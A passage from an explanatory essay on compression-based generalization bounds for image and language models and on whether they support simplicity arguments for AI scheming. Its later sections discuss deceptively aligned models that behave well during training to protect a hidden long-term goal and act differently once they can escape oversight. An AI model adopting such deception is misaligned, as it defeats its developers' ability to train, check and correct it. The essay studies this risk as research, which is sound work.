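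Such a preference might come from the training algorithm or from the network's architecture. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and some researchers think the resulting noise steers training towards good solutions. Lotfi and colleagues compared it with training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which removes this noise. On MNIST the guarantees were 11.55 percent with the noise and 11.20 percent without it. For one network on CIFAR-10 they were 74.7 and 75.3 percent. Lotfi and colleagues infer that the noise may help but is not needed to explain why networks generalize. Wilson attributes the preference mainly to the architecture. In a large network, the weight settings that fit the data and generalize may vastly outnumber those that fit but do not generalize, so almost any search would end at a setting that generalizes.

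The behaviour does not require a neural network either. Wilson describes an experiment with a Gaussian process, a statistical method in which the analyst specifies a prior over functions directly. It fitted CIFAR-10 without training errors even when some of the labels were wrong. As the number of wrong labels grew, its accuracy on new images fell gradually, and so did the probability its prior assigned to the training labels. That probability corresponds closely to a PAC-Bayes bound.

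### Guarantees for language models

Language models posed two new problems. First, they predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the tokens in a document depend on each other, whereas the standard proof needs independent examples. Second, the usual score for a language model is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gives to the correct next token, in bits per token. This score has no upper limit, because that probability can be close to zero.

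Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by counting each document as one example. For the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which keeps every probability above a fixed minimum. They trained the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose smallest version has 124 million weights, in a form that could be compressed extremely well. Their bounds guarantee that the model's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 96.41 percent of the time, and that its top hundred choices omit the correct token at most 58.34 percent of the time. Random guessing among about 50,000 tokens almost always fails both tests.

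The bound guaranteed the compressed model a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. Its measured loss on new text was 10.53, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,500. The same architecture with ordinary training scored 4.35, or about 1 in 20, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. Getting a useful guarantee therefore meant losing most of the model's ability, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

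Like the image bounds, these bounds depended on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each training sequence, the guarantee for the model's first choice became vacuous, while the guarantees for its top hundred choices and for bits per token worsened but remained nonvacuous. This is plausible, because a model can still predict which words belong to a topic when it cannot predict which comes next.

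Later in 2024, Lotfi and colleagues derived a bound that counts tokens instead of documents. Their proof compares the model's loss on each token with its expected loss given the preceding text. The differences average out over a long text even though the tokens depend on each other. The bound covers the average loss over contexts in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh. Because one of their datasets, OpenWebText, has 9 billion tokens, the compressed model can be far larger without making the bound useless. They took the published GPT-2, which writes good English, rounded its weights, and guaranteed a loss of at most 7.61 bits per token and a first-choice error of at most 74.8 percent.

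A sceptic might suspect that such a guarantee covers only trivial regularities, such as which words are common. Lotfi and colleagues tested this by computing bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of how often it followed the previous few. They compared these with versions of GPT-2 restricted to the same number of previous tokens:

| Previous tokens visible | GPT-2, guaranteed bits per token | Markov chain, guaranteed bits per token |
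|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

The Markov chain does better than GPT-2 when the context is at most one previous token. With longer contexts, the chain's table grows so fast that its bound soon becomes vacuous, while GPT-2's bound keeps improving. GPT-2 must therefore represent how a token depends on several others more compactly than by listing the combinations. However, most of the improvement comes from the first four tokens, so the bound is weaker evidence for patterns that span whole paragraphs.

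They also trained GPT-2 models on two kinds of number sequences, one generated by short formulas and one random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the formula-generated ones. This fits the idea that compression preserves learned patterns better than memorized facts.

### Whether guarantees improve with scale

Larger networks generally perform better, so a theory that explains generalization by short descriptions should not give them worse guarantees. Wilson claims that recent bounds become tighter as models grow, and that networks with more weights can take up less storage after training than networks with fewer. The published numbers only partly support these claims.

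The clearest evidence against it comes from Meta's LLaMA2 models. Lotfi and colleagues took versions that store each weight in about two bits and computed guarantees for them on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The third column below gives a rough estimate of the size penalty from the simple formula, assuming exactly two bits per weight, though the actual files are somewhat larger. The last column is the guarantee minus that penalty.

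| Model | Guaranteed first-choice error (%) | Estimated size penalty (points) | Remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 47.5 | 6.4 | 41.1 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 47.9 | 8.7 | 39.2 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 58.3 | 20.1 | 38.2 |

Apart from the penalty, the guarantee is mostly training error, which falls as the models grow. But the penalty rises faster, because ten times as many weights make the file ten times as large, which multiplies the penalty by the square root of ten. GPT-2's guarantee also worsened with size, from 74.8 percent at 124 million weights to 89.5 percent at 774 million. Among models trained on antibody sequences, the largest had the lowest loss on new sequences but the worst guarantee.

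The document-level bounds behave differently because, as with the image networks, the file lists only a limited set of adjustable numbers. Extra weights add nothing to the file unless training requires more of these numbers. Lotfi and colleagues report that the guarantees improve with model size on a fixed dataset, and they take this to disprove the claim that larger language models are merely better at repeating their training data. But the guarantee barely changes, going from 12.12 bits per token at 124 million weights to 11.95 at 458 million and 12.01 at 849 million. For first-choice error, the guarantee is slightly worse for the largest model (96.51 percent) than for the smallest (96.41 percent). The larger models may have been at a disadvantage, because Lotfi and colleagues had the computing budget to tune the settings thoroughly only for the smallest.

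The evidence for image models is also mixed. Wilson cites the 2022 bounds among those that tighten as models grow, and in one experiment they do, once the networks are large enough to fit all the training data. But Lotfi and colleagues list as a limitation that their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalize better. They suggest that a better compression method might reverse this preference.

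All these comparisons hold the dataset fixed, but developers usually train larger models on more text. If the 70-billion-weight LLaMA2 had the same remainder on ten times as many tokens, its penalty would shrink to 6.4 points and its guarantee would be about 44.5 percent, better than the smallest model's. For a given amount of computation, training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study how the guarantee changes as weights and tokens increase together at this ratio.

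Their bound also makes better use of the data. The earlier token-level penalty grows with the square root of file size divided by tokens. When a model's losses vary little around the values one would expect, the main penalty can instead be proportional to that ratio, which is much smaller. The gain is of the same kind as the one Catoni's formula brings for accurate image classifiers. In simplified form, the guarantee is

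loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

V is the vocabulary size, and C is approximately the number of weights per training token, times the bits per weight, times ln 2. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around its expected value. The term √(2C) is the loss added by mixing in uniform guessing, and the quantization gap is the loss added by rounding the weights. Loss is measured in nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits) per token.

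Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, which makes C about 1/9. The four penalties are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, for a total of about 1.8. Adding these to a training loss of around 2 nats gives a bound of about 3.8 nats. Random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is far from vacuous.

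They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. At a fixed 4 bits per weight, the guarantee improved with size. But C stays constant along the chosen path, and so do the two terms that depend only on it. At 4 bits, these two terms total about 2 nats, most of the penalty. Only the variation term and the quantization gap shrank, and together they total a fraction of a nat, so much of the improvement in the guarantee comes from the falling training loss. The trend excludes the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because the rounding method failed on it. The improvement from one model to the next is a measurement, so the word "provably" in the title applies only to the bound for each model.

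Finzi and colleagues argue that C itself should fall, using an estimate of how much information a model absorbs in training. They imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, and both then train on that token. They repeat this for the whole dataset, so the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Encoding the same data with the finished network would take a shorter message, and the difference in length is an estimate of the information in the network. This estimate does not depend on the number of weights.

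For the Pythia models, this estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. If the trend continues, a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would absorb only about three times as much information, so C would fall to about a third. At the sizes Finzi and colleagues tested, the estimate was still larger than the size of the rounded weights and gave worse guarantees. They expect it to become smaller at 20 to 30 billion weights. The estimate is also not a strict upper bound on the model's complexity, since that would require knowing the shortest possible encoding of the data given the model. They acknowledge this, and add that the argument does not explain why the complexity is low, because it takes the shape of the training curve as given.

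The dispute over scale depends partly on what is held fixed. With a fixed dataset and a fixed number of bits per weight, the guarantees get worse as the network grows. If the dataset grows in proportion to the network, they improve, though mostly for reasons other than greater compressibility. None of the published files for large language models supports the stronger claim that a larger network has a shorter description. That claim could still be true, because a file size is only an upper limit on description length.

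### The preference for simple sequences

Wilson also supports the claim about size with an experiment by Goldblum and colleagues that doesn't use a bound. They generated number sequences from short formulas built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it, and measured how much probability versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to sequences of different complexity.

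The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, much as it does under an Occam prior. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, assigned more probability to simple sequences than much smaller versions did. However, GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text and could have learned this bias from number patterns in it.

Goldblum and colleagues repeated the test with randomly weighted GPT-2 networks to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. Each network produced one binary sequence of ten symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0, 0, 0 has complexity 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 has complexity 2. The untrained networks produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained networks showed an even stronger bias.

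This is more direct evidence of a preference than any file size, because nobody compressed the networks or selected them for compressibility. But the preference is for simple output sequences, and the bounds depend on the length of the network's description, which can be very long even if the network outputs only zeros. Repetition is also a narrow kind of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well, because they do limited computation on each input. Any preference they have therefore cannot match the Occam prior exactly.

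### Guarantees for reinforcement learning

The bounds that come closest to measured performance concern further training on tasks with checkable answers. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported guaranteed minimum accuracies after such training for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. In all four areas, the guaranteed minimum was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before the further training.

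In this setting, the training problems are a random sample, and the model also chooses its tokens at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers behind each choice as part of the input. The answer is then fixed for a given problem and list of random numbers, so the usual proof applies. They estimated accuracy from 64 attempts at each of 4,096 problems, which made the uncertainty from the random choice of tokens negligible.

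The guarantees are tight because the training sets are large and the description of what changed is tiny. Each area had at least 438,000 training problems, and the database area had 2.5 million. The database guarantee was only 8 points below the accuracy of the uncompressed teacher model. In the other three areas, the limited number of training problems lowered the guarantee by 7 to 8 points, and compressing the teacher into the student lowered it by another 6 to 11.

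These results are narrower evidence for a simplicity bias than their tightness suggests, because the compressed file covers only the additional training. Zhu and colleagues tested a model of modest size and note that nobody has yet shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

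## What simplicity arguments for scheming need from description length

A compression bound depends on the length of a file that reproduces a whole network. Simplicity arguments for scheming concern the algorithm the network carries out, mainly the part that determines the model's goal. Some of these arguments require training to favour short descriptions, but others would hold even if it didn't.

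### The case for short goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives two arguments, one for each of two views of training, because researchers do not understand training well enough to choose between the views. One argument does not use description length. It assumes that small differences early in training can lead to very different models, so the outcome depends on which changes improve performance fastest. Suppose a model has picked up a rough goal such as getting gold coins. If training turns this into a long-term goal, a model that understands its training has a reason to do exactly what the trainers currently reward and collect its coins later. Hubinger argues that this change is small and improves the model's score at once.

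In the other picture, almost every training run ends at the simplest solution that fits the data. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view and measures simplicity by the length of the code for the algorithm that the weights implement. The question then is which kind of well-behaved model has the shortest code.

Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are varied enough to expose any misunderstanding. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video game level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around would correct this. After enough corrections of this kind, only models that fully understand what the trainers want get top scores. Hubinger considers three kinds of model that could do so:

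- An internally aligned model has the intended goal itself written into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the trainers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model is a schemer, with some other long-term goal.

Hubinger then divides the code into three parts:

length of the code = world model + planning procedure + goal

The world model contains the model's knowledge, and the planning procedure works out how to reach a goal. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so only their goals make their description lengths differ. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole training objective. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to it, but the pointer has to pick out the right thing in every situation. Hubinger compares this with a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. That rule is short,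 but it fails if a person raises the duckling, and a reliable rule would be longer. A schemer needs only the shortest possible long-term goal. A more complicated training objective therefore lengthens an aligned model's code but not a schemer's.

A schemer must also work out what the trainers want. Hubinger argues that it can do this while running, using knowledge that every capable model has, so the work takes computation but adds no code. Schemers are therefore somewhat slower than aligned models, and a training method that favoured fast algorithms would count against them. Hubinger doubts that such a method could compete. In one set of language models trained to translate, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. Hubinger concludes that real data follow short programs rather than fast ones, so developers who want models that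 generalize will move towards methods that favour short programs. Wilson explains generalization in a similar way, but Hubinger draws a pessimistic conclusion from the explanation.

Hubinger does not estimate how large the schemer's advantage is. A modest change to training might offset an advantage of about 10 bits, but developers might have to redesign training altogether to offset one of 10,000 bits. The advantage also depends on the objective. Predicting text is a simple objective, so Hubinger thinks a language model trained only on prediction is less likely to scheme than one trained further to win human approval.

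### Simplicity as an extra preference or a source of reward

Carlsmith calls Hubinger's measure "re-writing simplicity", because it requires imagining the network's algorithm rewritten in a language such as Python. He prefers "parameter simplicity", which counts how many of the network's weights the algorithm uses. This avoids the choice of a language, and it measures the use of a resource that is limited during training, since a network has a fixed number of weights. The two measures can differ. An algorithm that repeats one step a thousand times can be written as a short program, but a network that cannot loop may need separate weights for each repetition.

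Carlsmith also separates two ways simplicity could affect the outcome of training. It could help a model earn reward, because a model that stores its goal in fewer weights can use the others to perform better. Training could also favour simple models over more complex ones that earn the same reward, which would be an inductive bias. Carlsmith finds the argument from reward more compelling. It requires only that weights are scarce, so it could hold even if training had no inductive bias towards simplicity. The argument from inductive bias needs independent evidence. Carlsmith mentions experiments on networks with random weights as a possible source but has not examined them in depth.

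Even if training has such a bias, the usual explanation for it does not easily extend to goals. A preference for simple hypotheses helps a learner make predictions because the world contains simple patterns, but there is no "true" goal for a simple guess to match. Carlsmith compares a preference for simple goals to that of someone who believes there are no moral facts but still prefers simple moral theories, because simple theories tend to be right in areas that do have facts. Training could extend a preference for simplicity to goals in the same way, but evidence that networks find simple patterns in images or text does not show that it does.

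### How much a simpler goal could save

Carlsmith first estimates a generous upper limit on how many weights a simpler goal could save. Suppose a language model with a trillion weights uses 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, so a goal that doesn't require the concept of honesty saves at most a millionth of the network. But a schemer still needs that concept, because a model has to understand honesty to fake it. The simplicity argument therefore depends on how many extra weights it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the goal is a pointer into the world model, a pointer to a complicated concept may take no more weights than a pointer to a simple one.

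The argument can be repaired, and Carlsmith considers the repaired version the best one. Some concepts may be easier than others to turn into goals, and a schemer can have a much wider range of goals. Suppose the model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, far more than it needs. We can number them with 50 bits each, so an efficient pointer takes no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal has an average pointer and each bit takes one weight, a schemer saves at most 50 weights out of a trillion.

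Whether 50 weights are negligible depends on how simplicity enters the argument. They can hardly affect how much reward a model earns, but if training followed an Occam prior, saving 50 bits would multiply the odds of a schemer by about 10<sup>15</sup>. Carlsmith does not assume that training follows such a prior. A different description language could also reverse a difference as small as 50 bits.

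Carlsmith adds that training could overcome long odds against the honest model. If each step can halve the set of remaining candidates, 100 steps are enough to overcome odds of 2<sup>100</sup> to 1, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. This works only if training favours the honest model in some way. Carlsmith thinks it might, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning, and he thinks this disadvantage matters more than the advantage of a simpler goal. The extra reasoning might also require extra weights, contrary to Hubinger's assumption that the models differ only in their goals.

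The argument also implies that if training strongly favours the shortest goal, whatever path it takes, the goal need not have anything to do with the training tasks. In Carlsmith's example, if "maximize hydrogen" is the shortest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. Carlsmith finds this implausible. One could reply that goals which come up often in training are easier to represent, but the same would be true of the intended goal.

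Simplicity arguments are also in tension with the motive for scheming, because a schemer behaves well to protect its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with shorter ones, good behaviour protects a goal only if that goal is already the shortest, so the model has less reason to scheme. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small.

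### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this whole style of argument and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. They mainly criticize the counting argument, which is that many goals would lead a model to scheme and only a few would make it behave well without scheming, so if training is about equally likely to return any well-behaved model, it will probably return a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict version and does not rely on it. In the "hazy" version, Carlsmith argues only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to rule it out.

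Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts overfitting. Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contains 992 pairs. A function that gets these 992 right can give any answer to the other pairs, so nearly all functions that fit the training data are useless on new problems. If training were equally likely to produce any function that fits the data, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems. Networks trained on this task do generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot infer what training will produce by counting the possibilities of each kind.

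They parody the simplicity argument in a similar way. Outside the training set, an overfitted network can do something very simple, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalizes has to do something complex. By this reasoning, overfitting is simpler, so training should prefer it.

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function does not seem simple. In the addition example, a program that adds correctly on the 992 training pairs and answers zero everywhere else has to record which pairs are the exceptions. If the pairs were chosen at random, this takes about 18,000 bits, whereas a program for ordinary addition takes perhaps a few hundred. The overfitted solution is therefore far more complex by the measure Hubinger uses, so this parody fails. A schemer needs no list of exceptions, because it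 pursues one goal throughout, even though it behaves differently in training and afterwards.

The parody of the counting argument is harder to dismiss, and Hubinger and Carlsmith answer it differently. Hubinger says that Belrose and Pope made a basic mathematical mistake by counting functions instead of programs. Many programs compute the same function, since adding comments or other text can change a program without changing what it computes. Suppose we pick a string of 20,000 bits at random, and the computer ignores everything after the end of the program. If addition takes 500 bits, the other 19,500 can be anything, so 2<sup>19,500</sup> strings compute it. A program that memorizes the 992 sums needs about 14,000 bits to store them, which leaves at most 2<sup>6,000</sup> strings for all the memorizing functions together. So although there are far more memorizing functions than correct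 ones, far fewer programs compute them, and counting programs predicts that the network will generalize.

This answer saves the counting argument by turning it into a simplicity argument. About 2<sup>−L</sup> of the strings compute a function whose shortest program has L bits, so counting strings gives an Occam prior. Anyone who counts this way assumes that training resembles a random choice among programs, and that assumption needs evidence.

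Carlsmith answers that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had evidence about it. Suppose a town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones. If we learn that Bob went golfing and then ate at one of these restaurants, we should still think it quite likely that he chose a Chinese one. To draw a lesson about scheming, Belrose and Pope would have to name a property that explains why networks generalize and that schemers lack. Carlsmith points out that simplicity is an obvious candidate for the explanation, but schemers might have it too. The success of deep learning therefore refutes the strict counting argument but may support the argument from short goals.

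### Objections to the simplicity argument itself

Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" may just mean "likely", a problem Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. If so, we cannot use our intuitions about which goals sound simple to predict what training will produce.

Belrose and Pope argue that the known inductive biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues suggest that it can escape. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which might make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. These points are some evidence against scheming, but they don't rule it out. Language models already respond to small changes in wording, such as an added "not", and current models can carry out long chains of reasoning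 by writing out the steps.

Belrose and Pope raise a more basic objection to the separate term for the goal in Hubinger's formula. They doubt that a trained network has a distinct part that stores its goal and that training could fill with something shorter. Keeping the goal separate from the ability to pursue it is inefficient, because the network then has to retain knowledge that would be useful only for other goals. They expect networks to learn many situation-dependent habits, and they regard a goal as our summary of those habits. If so, the network may contain no separate goal whose length we could compare. Carlsmith replies that people do seem to have explicit goals that explain their behaviour. For example, somebody who buys a flight to New York usually has the goal of going there. Hubinger offers the three-part model as a convenient picture and does not insist that real networks look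 like it.

### Programs of varying length and networks of fixed size

In the discussion of the essay, Belrose raised an objection that applies to every appeal to Solomonoff induction. Deep learning adjusts the weights of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed before training starts, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Belrose argued that we therefore can't learn anything about neural networks from results about priors over programs, and that people who worry about scheming should study the research on how real networks generalize.

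Hubinger answered that the mathematics is easy to adapt to algorithms of a fixed size, and that the case for scheming does not depend on Solomonoff induction, which Hubinger had used only to show that the overfitting parody was inconsistent. Hubinger said that Kolmogorov complexity captures some important facts about how networks generalize but is badly wrong about others. Hubinger also said that the argument is not a proof and that experiments are a more promising way to settle the question.

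The addition example supports Hubinger's point about fixed size. All the strings in it are 20,000 bits long, yet functions with short programs still get the largest share of them, because the unused space lets many strings compute the same function. In neural networks too, some weights have no effect on the output, and different settings of the others can compute the same function. So the fixed number of weights does not by itself rule out a preference for short descriptions.

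It does not establish one either. The result for strings depends on a computer that ignores whatever follows the program, and nothing guarantees that the functions a network computes under the most weight settings are those with the shortest programs. Experiments can test whether they are by measuring the function-space prior, which is the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function.

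### Disagreement about what would be good news

Simple models sound safer, so one might expect people who worry about scheming to hope for evidence that deep learning has a built-in Occam's razor. Belrose (2023) took roughly this view in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, writing in the comments that neural networks favour simple functions and that this bias seemed, if anything, to be good news for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend.

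Hubinger disagreed in October 2023, writing that "essentially all of my hope" about the biases of neural networks came from their not being like a true simplicity prior. Hubinger therefore hopes that training departs from Solomonoff induction, for instance by favouring fast algorithms. If Wilson's reading of the compression bounds is right and deep learning comes close to Solomonoff induction, Hubinger has more reason to worry.

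Belrose and Hubinger meant different things by "simple". Belrose meant functions whose outputs vary slowly with their inputs, and replied to Hubinger that it would be a shock if the bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Belrose therefore never said that a preference for short programs would be good news. Both doubted that networks have a true Occam prior, although Hubinger thought they might come close enough to be dangerous. Strong evidence for such a prior would surprise Belrose and alarm Hubinger, while Wilson and Goldblum would take it as confirming their explanation of why deep learning works. Evidence for a preference for slowly varying functions would support Belrose's optimism but not Hubinger's premise.

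### The premises about training

The table lists what each argument in this debate assumes about training.

| Argument | What training has to be like | Needs a preference for short descriptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict counting argument | About equally likely to return any model that earns high reward | No, unless one counts programs |
| Hazy counting argument | Not known to disfavour schemers strongly | No |
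| Quickest improvement | Sensitive to its path, with scheming a short and rewarding step away | No |
| Simpler goals free up weights | So short of weights that saving a few raises reward | No, only goals that take fewer weights |
| Short goals as an inductive bias | Likely to return the model with the shortest code, whatever the path | Yes |
| Slowly varying functions (against scheming) | Biased against abrupt changes in behaviour | No |

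Only the argument that treats a preference for short goals as an inductive bias depends on the claim, which some researchers draw from the compression bounds, that deep learning favours simple hypotheses. For this argument to work, the preference for simplicity must also apply to the algorithm inside the network, the algorithm must have a separate goal, and the shortest scheming goal must be shorter than a pointer to what the trainers want.

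Neither side bases its case on compression bounds, although nonvacuous bounds for deep networks have existed since 2017. Hubinger relies on the translation experiment, on comparisons between trained networks and randomly drawn ones, and on "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns the exact rule. Carlsmith cites work on random networks, and Belrose and Pope cite the bias toward slowly varying functions. Anyone using the bounds to support Hubinger's premise has to show that being able to compress a trained network into a short file is evidence of what training favours.

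## The case that tight bounds do not show what training prefers

To compute a tight compression bound, researchers need only one network that fits the data fairly well and has a short description. Finding one shows that such networks exist. It doesn't show that training favours them, which would mean that ordinary training returns them more often than other networks that fit the data equally well.

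The bound cannot show that training favours simple hypotheses, because it does not depend on how researchers found the network. Any evidence of a preference has to come from how they obtained the network and what they allowed training to do.

### The ceiling on file size

For the tightest image bounds, Lotfi and colleagues let training change a network only in a limited number of random directions, and they rounded the number for each direction to one of a few levels. With 3,500 directions and seven levels, these numbers take at most 3,500 × log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 9,800 bits, and the rest of the file that stores the network adds a few hundred. The two choices therefore limit the file to about 1.2 KB before training starts.

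The table compares this ceiling, calculated from the published settings, with the file sizes that Lotfi and colleagues report for networks trained from scratch. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | Directions | Levels | Largest possible file (KB) | Reported file (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 2,500 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SVHN | 3,500 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
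| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 11 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

The files are nearly as long as the restriction allows. Arithmetic coding shortened them by roughly 15 percent at most, and it would have saved much more if training had concentrated the numbers on one or two levels. The files are short almost entirely because of the restriction, and the researchers chose how tight to make it.

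The result shows that such a small family contains networks that fit the data as well as these do. Training could not favour short solutions if there were none, so the result rules out one way the claim might have been false. But it provides little evidence about what training does when long solutions are also available, because none were available in these experiments.

When Lotfi and colleagues used pruning instead, they trained all the weights first, which is closer to ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 they had to stop after deleting 52 percent of the weights, because accuracy was falling significantly. The compressed network took 57.8 KB, almost 50 times as much as with random directions, and the upper bound on its error rate was 100 percent. It also took more space than a plain list of the 50,000 training labels, which needs only 20.3 KB. A better encoding might still give a short description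 of the network, but the evidence for extreme compressibility comes from networks trained in a way that allowed only highly compressible solutions.

The guarantees for GPT-2 and LLaMA2 do cover networks that developers trained in the ordinary way, but the compression is much milder. At two bits per weight, the largest LLaMA2 model takes up more than 17 gigabytes, and its guarantee is nonvacuous only because the dataset is so large. Mild compression is weak evidence of a simple solution, because it also works on networks that have memorized random labels.

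### From the compressed network to the ordinary one

The published numbers for CIFAR-10 make it doubtful that the compressed network is a shorter version of the one ordinary training would have produced. Catoni's formula, applied to the guarantee of 58.2 percent, implies that the compressed network got roughly 30 percent of its training images wrong. Ordinary networks get almost none wrong, so the two networks must give different answers on about three in ten training images.

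Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether a compressed network's performance can be used to bound the original's error. They also write that although compressibility implies generalization, "we make no claims about the reverse direction". But anyone who argues that ordinary networks must be simple because they generalize relies on that reverse direction.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way to give guarantees for ordinary networks without changing how they are trained. They use a second network, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available. If the ordinary network gets an image wrong, then either the surrogate gets it wrong too or the two networks disagree. It follows that

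error rate of the ordinary network ≤ error rate of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Checking whether two networks agree does not require correct labels, so Bazinet and colleagues count disagreements on unlabelled images kept out of training. They then calculate the highest true disagreement rate compatible with that count at the chosen confidence level.

For CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, and it misclassified 5.84 percent of the test images. The compressed surrogate misclassified 14.95 percent, and its error rate was guaranteed to be at most 20.15 percent. Disagreement between the two networks added about 15 points, giving the ordinary network a guarantee of 35.06 percent at 99 percent confidence. For MNIST, the guarantee was 3.45 percent and the measured error was 0.50 percent. These guarantees are much tighter than those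 from earlier methods that leave the network unchanged. For the same CIFAR-10 network, a bound calculated from the size of the weights was more than 10<sup>21</sup> percent, and one that divides the space of images into regions was 90.58 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

However, compression contributes very little to these guarantees. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the CIFAR-10 surrogate on half of the training images without any restriction. Its file is only 0.03 KB, about 250 bits, because it describes only a small addition that they trained afterwards. They searched extensively for good settings, but the best bound still came from additions that improved the surrogate only marginally, if at all. Their tightest CIFAR-10 guarantee, 17.36 percent, has no penalty for complexity. They obtained it by training a surrogate on a random subset of the images and testing it on the rest.

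Even with a surrogate compressed from scratch, the method would transfer only the error guarantee to the ordinary network, not the short description. Suppose we take a surrogate with a short description and change its answers on a patternless 5 percent of all possible images. The new classifier has no short description, but it agrees with the surrogate 95 percent of the time, so its guarantee is only about five percentage points worse. Bazinet and colleagues present their method's lack of assumptions about the ordinary network as a strength, but it also means that their guarantee places no limit on how complex that network is.

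### The audit by Zhang and Louis

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, ask more generally whether the quantities researchers use to explain generalization behave as an explanation should. A network's accuracy usually changes little if we switch to a similar optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or alter the learning rate slightly. They argue that a quantity that captures the cause of that accuracy should be about as stable.

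Their audit keeps the network architecture and the data fixed and changes one training setting at a time. They then follow each quantity as the training set grows, as training continues after the network has fitted every example, and as the task gets harder. They make the task harder by corrupting some labels or by moving from MNIST to FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. One quantity is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network. For a 50-layer network on FashionMNIST, it started near 10<sup>5</sup> with one optimizer and near 0.1 with another, although the two versions had similar error rates.

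File size does not measure how large the weights are, so Zhang and Louis examine compression bounds separately. They recompute the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with training sets of different sizes, and split each bound into the compressed network's training error and the penalty for its description length.

The compressed network's training error was large, and it rose towards the test error as the number of examples grew. Zhang and Louis conclude that this error, rather than the complexity of the network, mainly determines the bound. Since modern networks often have almost no training error, they write that such a bound is "arguably measuring the quality of the compression scheme" rather than why the original network generalizes. The published bounds support this better for CIFAR-10, where training error accounts for a little over half of the 58.2 percent, than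 for MNIST, where it accounts for only about 4 of the 11.6 points.

The description length stayed almost the same however many training examples there were. This held for both datasets, and for CIFAR-10 it held with 10,000 directions as well as with 3,500. Zhang and Louis object that a measure of complexity should reflect how much more there is to learn from a larger training set.

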